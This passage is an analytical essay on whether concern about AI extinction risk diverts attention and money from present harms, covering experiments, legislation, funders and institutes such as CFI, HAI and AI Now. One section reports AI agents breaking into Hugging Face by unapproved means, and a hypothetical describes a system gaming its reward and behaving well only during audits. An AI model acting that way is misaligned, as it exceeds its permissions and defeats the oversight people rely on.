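A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if every effect were zero, three or four tests would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The adjusted p-values correct for this. The only sign of distraction is the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment, which just misses the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

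This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, goes too far in treating the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. The participants saw five headlines, not years of news coverage. They could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a foundation with $10 million to spend can't give all of it to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

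People who fear extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about nearer problems such as jobs and mental health. They argued that talk of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. Several of them work for campaigning organisations and so have an interest in which messages succeed, but their advice is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about extinction drew attention away from present harms.

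### Governments and companies

Officials have less freedom than survey participants because they can draft only a limited number of laws each year. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction had led politicians to neglect present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

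The Californian example is now dated, because Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, the following year. But California already had its deepfake laws by then. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the question, but readers can check the legislation themselves.

Critics have a better case when they turn to companies' own rules. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), describes the frameworks in which leading AI developers promise to add safeguards when a model becomes too dangerous. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few set out what the company will do if a model treats black users worse than white ones. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Under Nvidia's framework, cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination go to an ethics committee.

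This shows that companies left discrimination out of their frameworks, but not that fear of catastrophe made them do so. Without that fear, they might have written frameworks about discrimination or none at all. Comparing how companies handled discrimination before and after they adopted these frameworks would be more informative.

### What the money would otherwise have paid for

A grant for long-term risk takes money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. If Leverhulme had not funded CFI, it would probably have funded a centre on an unrelated subject, since its competition was open to any subject. Open Philanthropy supported AI safety through a programme on global catastrophic risks, so the money would more likely have gone to preventing pandemics than to correcting biased software.

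The Fund is a clearer case of diversion because its donors had set their money aside for AI in the public interest. They could have spent GovAI's grant on another study of fairness, though the grant was a very small part of that money.

Recent funding commitments are harder to compare. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed 73.5 million to "AI for humanity" across 144 organisations. This is one of three large commitments whose grants have so far supported work such as policy research, journalism and advocacy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on "AI resilience". Anthropic announced $10 million for research on AI's economic effects.

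The $25 billion and the 73.5 million are not comparable as the budgets of two rival camps. The OpenAI Foundation had pledged its money but not yet spent it, the pledge also covers other causes, and better defences against cyberattacks would help with both present harms and long-term risk. A proper test would track whether the same donors' grants for present harms fell over time as their grants for long-term risk rose.

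Far more money goes to building AI than to studying its present harms or long-term risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024. Some critics say talk of extinction increases such investment by making the technology sound all-powerful. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this and suggested the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear.

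### Two groups of researchers

Researchers' time is limited too. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who had written with whom across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author through a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the two labels at random.

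The fields are separate, but less so than the 83.1% figure suggests. About half (51%) of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. With random labels the figure was still 53%, so it mostly reflects how a few prolific people connect any research network.

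Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how far 3,555 papers on AI ethics or AI safety engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as confrontational, and ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but a paper could get this label simply by not mentioning the other field. A paper that tests a medical program for bias, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

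Neither study can show that one field grew at the other's expense. Silva and Oduro come closer, with 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook the share on ethics. But the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so a field's share could fall while its number of papers rose. The ethics conferences in the sample did not shrink as safety research grew. They went from 138 papers to 459, slightly faster growth than the total, though ethics might have grown even faster without the competition.

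Silva and Oduro also found that 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. This suggests that safety research is no substitute for ethics research. However, part of the gap comes from how they sorted the papers. They had a language model put each paper in a single class, and their definitions assigned research on discrimination to ethics.

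### How uncertain, and how extreme

The claim that the future risk is speculative is partly about its probability. Suppose a faulty medical program will certainly kill 10,000 people, and a superintelligence has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion. The superintelligence's expected death toll is eight million, so the risk from it looks far more important. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 8,000 and the medical program matters more. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, given human-level AI. That figure is an opinion that can't be checked against a record of past extinctions.

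Some sceptics think work on the problem is premature even if the danger is real. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, the two authors quote his remark as a doubt about whether anyone can do useful work on the problem yet. They thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" hid disagreements of this kind, and split them into four dimensions. The table applies these to three examples:

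| Dimension | Biased benefits software | Surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent | A hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capabilities*: how advanced the AI is | Existing | Existing or slightly better | Far more advanced |
| *Impacts*: how far ahead the effects lie | Immediate | From now into the distant future | Probably distant |
| *Certainty*: how well people understand the problem | Well | Partly | Poorly |
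| *Extremity*: how large the harm is | Severe for those affected | Very large | Possibly extinction |

A permanent dictatorship enabled by existing AI would be both a near-term and a long-term concern. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such cases, in which existing AI has very long-lasting effects. Considering capabilities and impacts together, they placed AI Now firmly among groups studying the immediate effects of existing systems, while CFI's work covered a much wider range.

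Separating the dimensions can also prevent pointless arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's warning never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. Etzioni and Bostrom's actual disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether work on it could help. Clearer terms would not settle that, or whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future generations.

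Experts' concerns also span both present harms and long-term risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the harms that concerned them most between 2025 and 2030, with three choices each. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while disinformation (22.1%) and AI with dangerous capabilities (21.6%) were almost level.

### Cooperation without agreement

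Cave, CFI's director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its founders, answered the distraction argument in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present policy, because today's rules and research could shape what comes later, and that people worried about the present could benefit from the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. The first argument is more convincing, since a lawyer helping people whose benefits a computer program has cut may have little use for a forecast about 2060.

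*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI systems may worsen other existential risks, which gives people focused on long-term risk another reason to care about these systems. For example, automated false rumours might stop people from cooperating during a severe pandemic. This argument weakens the claim that present harms and long-term risks need different remedies, but it values preventing present harms partly for what they might lead to. Someone wrongly denied care by an algorithm deserves help whether or not it affects humanity's survival.

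*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that people focused on present harms and people focused on long-term risk cooperate without first agreeing on their reasons. It borrows the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they can't soon settle a deep dispute but urgently need to act on a practical problem. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since its supporters did not have to agree on where rights come from.

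Stix and Maas supported the proposal with two historical cases. In the 1960s, technical and social scientists agreed on specific goals for limiting missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The nanotechnology community, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas thought this had cost it political influence. Two cases can't prove that unity works, because many other things influenced both outcomes.

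Stix and Maas suggested four areas where people concerned with present harms and people concerned with long-term risk could agree: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and systems that let authorities steer people's behaviour in ways they cannot see. They admitted that such agreements may break down when circumstances change, or may end a debate that would have produced a better policy. Agreeing on a certification scheme with named safety tests would be much more useful than agreeing only that companies should be "responsible", which would settle almost nothing.

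### An opaque system from both sides

Suppose a city uses a large neural network to decide which families to investigate for housing fraud, and stops their payments during the investigation. A mother loses her rent money. Officials can't tell her why, because they don't know how the network reached its result, so she can't show that it confused her with someone else.

Someone concerned with present harms would want her to get a reason in plain words and an appeal to an official who can restore the money. The city should also check whether the network makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Someone concerned with long-term risk would worry that nobody knows what the network has learned to pursue. If the designers rewarded it for quickly closed cases, it may have learned to pick families who are unlikely to appeal. Auditors could probably discover this, but a far more capable system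 might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over.

People concerned with present harms and people concerned with long-term risk could both support a law that required outside tests before a city used an opaque AI system, records of every decision, and a way to suspend the system, without agreeing on why opacity is dangerous. Stix and Maas make this point about tools for steering people, which threaten personal autonomy now and might later let one generation impose its values on all later ones.

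Their research needs overlap less. The city could replace the network with a simple points system that anyone can read, which would help the mother, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how large networks work inside. A method that shows engineers how those networks work might never reach her, as CFI's researchers found with existing explanation tools. A foundation with money for only one project would have to choose, even though Roytburg and Miller are right that opacity is a shared problem. The distraction argument therefore applies more strongly to research budgets than to laws.

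### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI acting outside its makers' control became a present harm as well as a future risk. Before then, critics could describe it as mostly a problem for the future.

People worried about long-term risk can see the incident as an early, limited form of what they had warned about. The agents pursued their task by means their makers had not approved. If existing systems can escape a test environment, it seems unwise to assume that engineers will easily contain much more capable ones.

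Someone in Crawford's tradition can read the incident as a company's failure, in which OpenAI ran powerful software without adequate barriers and another business suffered. This resembles the Uber crash in Arizona, where the company's decisions and weak rules mattered more than any intent on the machine's part. This reading can be true alongside the other. Its remedies are liability, inspection and better security, which people can demand without a theory of superintelligence.

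The incident alone does not show that AI could cause extinction. The usual argument, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, also requires a machine that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, resists correction and becomes too capable for anyone to stop. The break-in fits only the earlier steps, in which people fail to specify what they want and the machine gathers resources, such as access to servers. It is not evidence that a machine can improve itself that far, or that people could not stop a later system.

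Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that people will one day permanently lose control of AI. She puts the probability of a break-in like this by 2026 at 95% if that is going to happen and 80% if it isn't, because careless companies can cause such incidents either way. After the break-in, her estimate should rise only to about 6%. Someone who had thought such incidents almost impossible unless people would eventually lose control should change her mind much more.

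The incident weakens the claim that loss of control is purely speculative, but it does not affect the claims about attention and money. It also gives the two sides a practical issue on which to reach the kind of agreement Stix and Maas proposed. They could ask governments to make companies isolate their agents properly, report break-ins promptly and compensate victims, while still disagreeing about the chance of extinction.

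## What decided each mandate: funders, founders or existing organisations

The distraction argument applies most strongly to research budgets, so it matters who decides what a budget is for. At the five bodies, the donors or the founders may have decided this, or the founders may have avoided work that other organisations were already doing. How donors awarded the money may also have mattered.

### Four explanations

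Each explanation predicts something about the mandates:

- *The donor's wishes.* Donors pay for the subjects they care about and leave out the rest. The same donor should then produce much the same scope wherever he gives.
- *The founders' earlier work.* People who start an institute continue what they were already doing, so their earlier writing should predict its mandate better than the donor's opinions do.
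- *Division of labour.* Founders leave out subjects that a neighbouring organisation covers. If the neighbour closes, they should become more willing to take those subjects up.
- *The form of the award.* In an open competition the applicants choose the subject, so the winners' mandates should vary widely. Donors who pool their money need subjects that all of them accept, while a single donor can ask for whatever he likes.

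These explanations often predict the same mandate. Suppose a donor who worries about unemployment gives £5 million to a labour economist, who opens a centre on automation. Both the donor's wishes and the economist's earlier work predict that choice. To tell which one decided the mandate, one would have to know whether she would have opened the same centre with money from a donor who worried about war.

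In the table, *documented* means that the people involved, or their records, show what part a factor played, even a small one. *Inferred* means that the known facts suggest an answer, but nobody has confirmed it. *Unknown* means that the known facts don't suggest an answer.

| Body | Donor's wishes | Founders' earlier work | Division of labour | Form of the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Documented: the Trust left the subject open | Documented: the founders developed the bid at CSER | Inferred: they chose a broader remit than CSER's | Documented: applicants in an open competition chose the subject |
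| The Fund | Documented: donors listed the questions and helped to govern | Inferred: the host centres already worked on similar subjects | Unknown: donors named other AI projects, but no existential-risk group | Inferred: several donors had to agree |
| AI Now | Unknown: Ford paid for a civil rights post, but other terms are unclear | Documented: Crawford had already defended the same priorities | Documented for the 2016 workshop, inferred for the institute | Unknown: it had several separate grants |
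| HAI | Unknown: the terms of the founding gifts are unclear | Documented: Li and Etchemendy wrote the three principles | Unknown: AI100 was a partner, with no stated division | Inferred: a university planning exercise gave academics an early say |
| Oxford's institute | Inferred: its subjects fit Schwarzman's concerns | Inferred: they also fit Shadbolt's | Inferred: FHI already studied superintelligence | Unknown: there was one main donor, but his terms are unclear |

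The best-supported explanation is that the founders' earlier work decided the mandate, and documents support it in three of the five cases. At CFI the donor, the Leverhulme Trust, played a small part. Trinity College, Cambridge, reported that the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, called the four new centres a "vote-of-confidence in the quality of the UK's outstanding researchers". He was praising researchers rather than choosing a subject, and the other three centres had nothing to do with AI. But the Trust still chose this bid over its rivals, and Marshall did not explain why.

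Donors had more documented influence at the Fund, but they shared it. Of the eight principals Knight Foundation lists, only three represented donors. Four came from the two host centres, and the eighth was Danielle Citron, a law professor. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, wanted designers to consider ethics and accountability from the start, while Joi Ito of the Media Lab wanted to stop machines from spreading human prejudices, according to Omidyar Network. Both aims suit grants to address present harms, so it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

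The host centres may have had more influence on machine morality. The Media Lab launched the Moral Machine six months before the donors listed the design of ethical technology among their questions, so the donors probably knew that one of the Fund's hosts was already working on it.

There is little sign that the Fund deliberately left long-term risk to others. The donors said there was room for many approaches and named five: the White House's work, Data & Society, the Partnership on AI (a group founded by technology companies), AI100 and AI Now. If they had meant to leave long-term risk to existential risk researchers, they would probably have mentioned FHI or the Future of Life Institute. Of the five they named, only AI100 listed superintelligence as a topic, and its first panel had just dismissed the danger.

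### Reid Hoffman's gifts

Reid Hoffman's donations are a good test of a donor's influence because they went to three organisations with different aims. In December 2015, OpenAI named him among the donors who had together committed $1 billion to it, but did not state his share (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI's founders thought AI might eventually match people at nearly every intellectual task. They wrote that such AI could do damage that was hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly". They were concerned about long-term risk, although OpenAI also meant to build the technology.

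Thirteen months later Hoffman pledged $10 million to the Fund, which spent nearly all its money on existing or imminent systems. He and Michelle Yee then funded a grant programme at HAI. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI Hoffman-Yee Research Grants* (2019), about six teams would receive up to $500,000 each in the first year, and up to three of them could each receive $2 million more over the next two years, for a total of about $9 million at most.

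Applicants had to work within the three areas that Li and Etchemendy had already set out in their principles. Teams from 22 departments applied, and Stanford University (2020) said the first winners were selected for boldness, ingenuity and potential impact. Hoffman chaired HAI's advisory council and may have helped choose its direction in private, but his grants followed a scope that HAI's founders had set.

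So organisations with the same donor had different scopes. Donors could still have decided the mandates if Hoffman wanted something different from each organisation. For example, he could have left human-level AI out of the Fund because he had already paid OpenAI to think about it. But he doesn't seem to have said so, and almost any set of gifts could be explained this way.

Hoffman's own opinions were broad enough to suit all three. He traced his interest in AI to a dinner at which Elon Musk told him to look into it, according to Newcomer's *Reid Hoffman*. In Goldman's *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI* (2025), he said that people should be curious and mostly optimistic about new technology, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its mission was to benefit humanity as much as possible. A donor with that aim could pay for research on bail software or on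 superintelligence, and leave the choice to the people he was funding. However, these are recollections from years later, and by then Hoffman had invested in OpenAI's commercial arm through his foundation.

### Schwarzman's two universities

Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing in October 2018, eight months before Oxford announced his gift of £150 million. He said that AI could cause high unemployment and "could destabilize society if it happens too fast", and compared it with the internet, whose inventors had not thought enough about bullying and false news (Kirka, 2019, *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies*). He also told the BBC that most governments were unprepared and would have to rely on universities for help (Hellard, *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research*).

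One of the two gifts paid for a college of computing at MIT, and the other for a home for the humanities at Oxford that includes an institute of philosophers. Each university was already strong in the field it expanded, so the difference points more to the founders' choices than to the donor's.

The donor's views explain more about what Oxford left out. Schwarzman did not mention extinction or machines with goals of their own in either interview, and the Oxford planners did not mention them either. His worry about jobs appears on their list of subjects. But the planners could have reached the same list without him, since Shadbolt cared about similar problems and few donors were asking for research on extinction.

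### A funder that began with long-term risk

Open Philanthropy chose the subject first and then looked for someone to study it, the reverse of what the Leverhulme Trust had done. In 2016 it made risks from advanced AI a major priority for the year, and its staff began to discuss a new academic centre with Stuart Russell, whose work they had considered supporting before. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

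Its staff published their reasons, writing that a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and would let people already in the field spend more time on it. They also expected a well-funded centre at a major university to help the subject gain acceptance as a normal part of machine learning. They thought Russell was more focused on reducing these risks than any other mainstream academic of his seniority they knew of.

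They also recorded a forecast that others could check, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

Russell's centre is the clearest case of a funder choosing long-term risk, but the founder's earlier work still mattered. Open Philanthropy picked Russell because he already shared its concern. The list of possible research topics began with value alignment, his own subject, and included philosophical questions such as what an ideal system of values would be like. The funding mainly affected whether the centre would exist. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew of nobody else likely to provide it.

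Russell also headed CFI's team at Berkeley, so two funders were supporting his work on the same problem. He expected about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, or $150,000 a year, compared with $1.1 million a year from Open Philanthropy's grant. Value alignment was one of seven projects at CFI, whereas the Berkeley centre was founded to work on it.

The comparison suggests that the form of the award affected each centre's scope. The Leverhulme competition rewarded a new mix of disciplines, whereas Open Philanthropy had a single cause and wanted specialists. But the two centres also had different leaders, and Price might have wanted a broad centre whoever funded it. Open Philanthropy later renewed the Berkeley grant with $11,955,246 over five years, again giving potential risks from advanced AI as the reason.

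### The charge against technology money

Some critics think technology companies' wishes explain much of what AI ethics became. Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's group at the Media Lab and left in August 2019, when Ito apologised for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge. Ito soon resigned.

In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame argued that Silicon Valley had promoted AI ethics to avoid restrictive laws. A government can rely on companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies can accept the first two, and research on making software fairer helps them because it suggests that engineers can fix a harmful product. When several cities banned face recognition, for example, Microsoft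 was lobbying for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

The most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California law that would replace cash bail with software that predicts which defendants are risky to release. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of such software. They thought the draft treated injustice as a technical fault that better data would fix. Ito agreed in private that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member.

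This shows how a university can lend its name to a position that its own researchers reject. It is weaker evidence about the donors' influence. Most of the Fund's money came from Hoffman and Omidyar as individuals, and Ochigame told Ito that the lab could be bold because it had tens of millions of dollars from such people and from foundations. If Ochigame was right, the donors were not holding Ito back, and his friendships with executives and investors better explain his caution.

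Bail software is also a poor example for the charge because, as Ochigame admits, none of the Partnership's major companies sold it, so they had no such product to protect. They may still have wanted lawmakers to get used to the idea that technical fixes are enough, but the emails Ochigame quotes do not prove it.

### Counting the ties

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure how common financial ties to technology companies were. They began with the history of tobacco. From 1954 American tobacco companies paid for a large programme of independent research, and much of it was good science. But most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking on health, and some went to other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. A funder can therefore steer a field by choosing which questions to pay for, without anyone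 faking a result.

The two authors then examined the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They checked whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020. Many professors did not disclose enough about their funding, so the last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares.

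| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The 58% for AI ethics is the same as for AI researchers in general, so these figures give no sign that companies were singling out ethicists. They suggest that companies paid for a lot of AI research, and that many of the computer scientists who wrote about ethics came from the same departments.

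When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and money for graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known funding had a tie to a company. They identified 17 position papers on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that 10 had at least one author with a tie to a company.

By that standard, Crawford and Calo's *Nature* article had a tie to industry because Crawford worked for Microsoft, yet they accused companies of testing AI on the public. Mohamed Abdalla had himself interned at Google. A tie is a reason to read someone's work more carefully, but it isn't enough to predict their conclusions. A better study would compare the conclusions of researchers with and without company funding.

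Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that the four universities they studied are all elite and attract more funding than most. They did not claim that companies intended to distort research. The tobacco companies' intentions became clear only after lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla thought companies could influence research without planning to, because a researcher who depends on a company's grants may come to share its view of which problems are worth solving.

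### What the charge leaves unexplained

Some of the Fund's record counts against Ochigame's criticism. Its grant to the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts helped to win local bans on face surveillance, the kind of restrictive law Ochigame wanted. AI Now criticised Google while taking industry money. Omidyar funded both the Fund and The Intercept, the magazine that attacked the Fund. Ochigame accepted that some of the research was useful, but thought most well-funded work suited the companies.

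Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy* says that donors "cannot dictate research topics", make decisions about staff or control what researchers publish, and it promises an annual list of donors. But it also allows a donor to restrict a gift to one area of research or one project, so it protects researchers from interference better than it protects the institute's overall choice of subjects. For example, a company can pay for a new professor of robotics.

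The charge of corporate influence is about regulation and corporate power more than long-term risk. Neither Ochigame nor the Abdallas claimed that companies had kept superintelligence off the agenda. A centre could ignore extinction without taking any company money, or study nothing else with money from OpenAI, which the Abdallas would also count as corporate influence. So even if the charge is correct, it does not explain why the Fund gave long-term risk so little attention or why CFI's founders gave it so much.

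### What donors can choose in 2026

At Stanford, the founders' scope has outlasted Hoffman's leadership of the advisory council. By June 2026, Li and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, were the council's joint chairs, according to Stanford HAI's *About*. The grants Hoffman and Yee pay for continued, and the call for proposals in Stanford University's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant, Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still covered the same three areas as in 2019.

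Donors can have more influence when they pay for posts. In *Support HAI*, Stanford HAI asks for money to attract senior researchers in five priority areas: the science of intelligence, technology for health and ageing, foundation models, robotics and sustainability. Endowing a post costs at least $6 million, and HAI seeks another $2 million to help each new researcher get started. None of the five areas is safety or long-term risk, though a specialist in foundation models might study both.

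The institute and its donors share control, because the institute writes the list and the donors choose which items to fund. If donors paid for three posts in health and none in foundation models, HAI would be more focused on medicine in ten years, even if no donor had ever told a researcher what to do. The change would not be apparent from its mission statement.

Other institutes raise money differently. The Leverhulme Trust's 2026 competition again lets applicants choose the subject. Open Philanthropy's grants show that a funder can also choose a cause first and build a centre around it. It is unclear how common each method has become.

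### The records that would settle it

Some of the evidence is already public. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the Berkeley grant, and the evaluation of the Fund lists what each recipient got. Stanford names the donors behind its endowed posts. For example, its *Stanford Institute For Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* lists a professorship from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, but the professorship's title doesn't show what the foundation asked for in return.

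Private letters, drafts and contracts are more useful here than the five bodies' announcements. For CFI, the relevant documents are the drafts of the application, the reviewers' comments and the minutes of the Leverhulme trustees. If an early draft was mostly about superintelligence and a reviewer asked for something broader, the funder had more influence than it now appears to have had. If the first draft was already broad, the founders chose the broad mandate themselves.

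The minutes of the Fund's governing board and a list of rejected proposals would show whether anyone asked for money to study superintelligence and what the donors said. AI Now's early grant agreements with Microsoft, Google and DeepMind would show whether the companies attached conditions. For HAI, one would check whether the founding gift agreements or the ideas that Stanford's staff and students submitted in 2017 included long-term risk.

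Anyone can request Cambridge's and Oxford's copies of these papers under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, although the universities may withhold confidential or commercially sensitive parts. The Act does not cover the Leverhulme Trust, a private charity, or Stanford, a private American university.

A single document could help most in the case of Oxford, where three of the four explanations are inferred and the fourth is unknown. The university could publish Shadbolt's original proposal with its date, the gift agreement, and any letters between the planners and the Faculty of Philosophy about FHI. If Shadbolt listed face recognition, drones and jobs before anyone approached Schwarzman, the donor did not choose those subjects. If a letter showed that FHI was expected to cover superintelligence, it would confirm the division of labour that is now only inferred.
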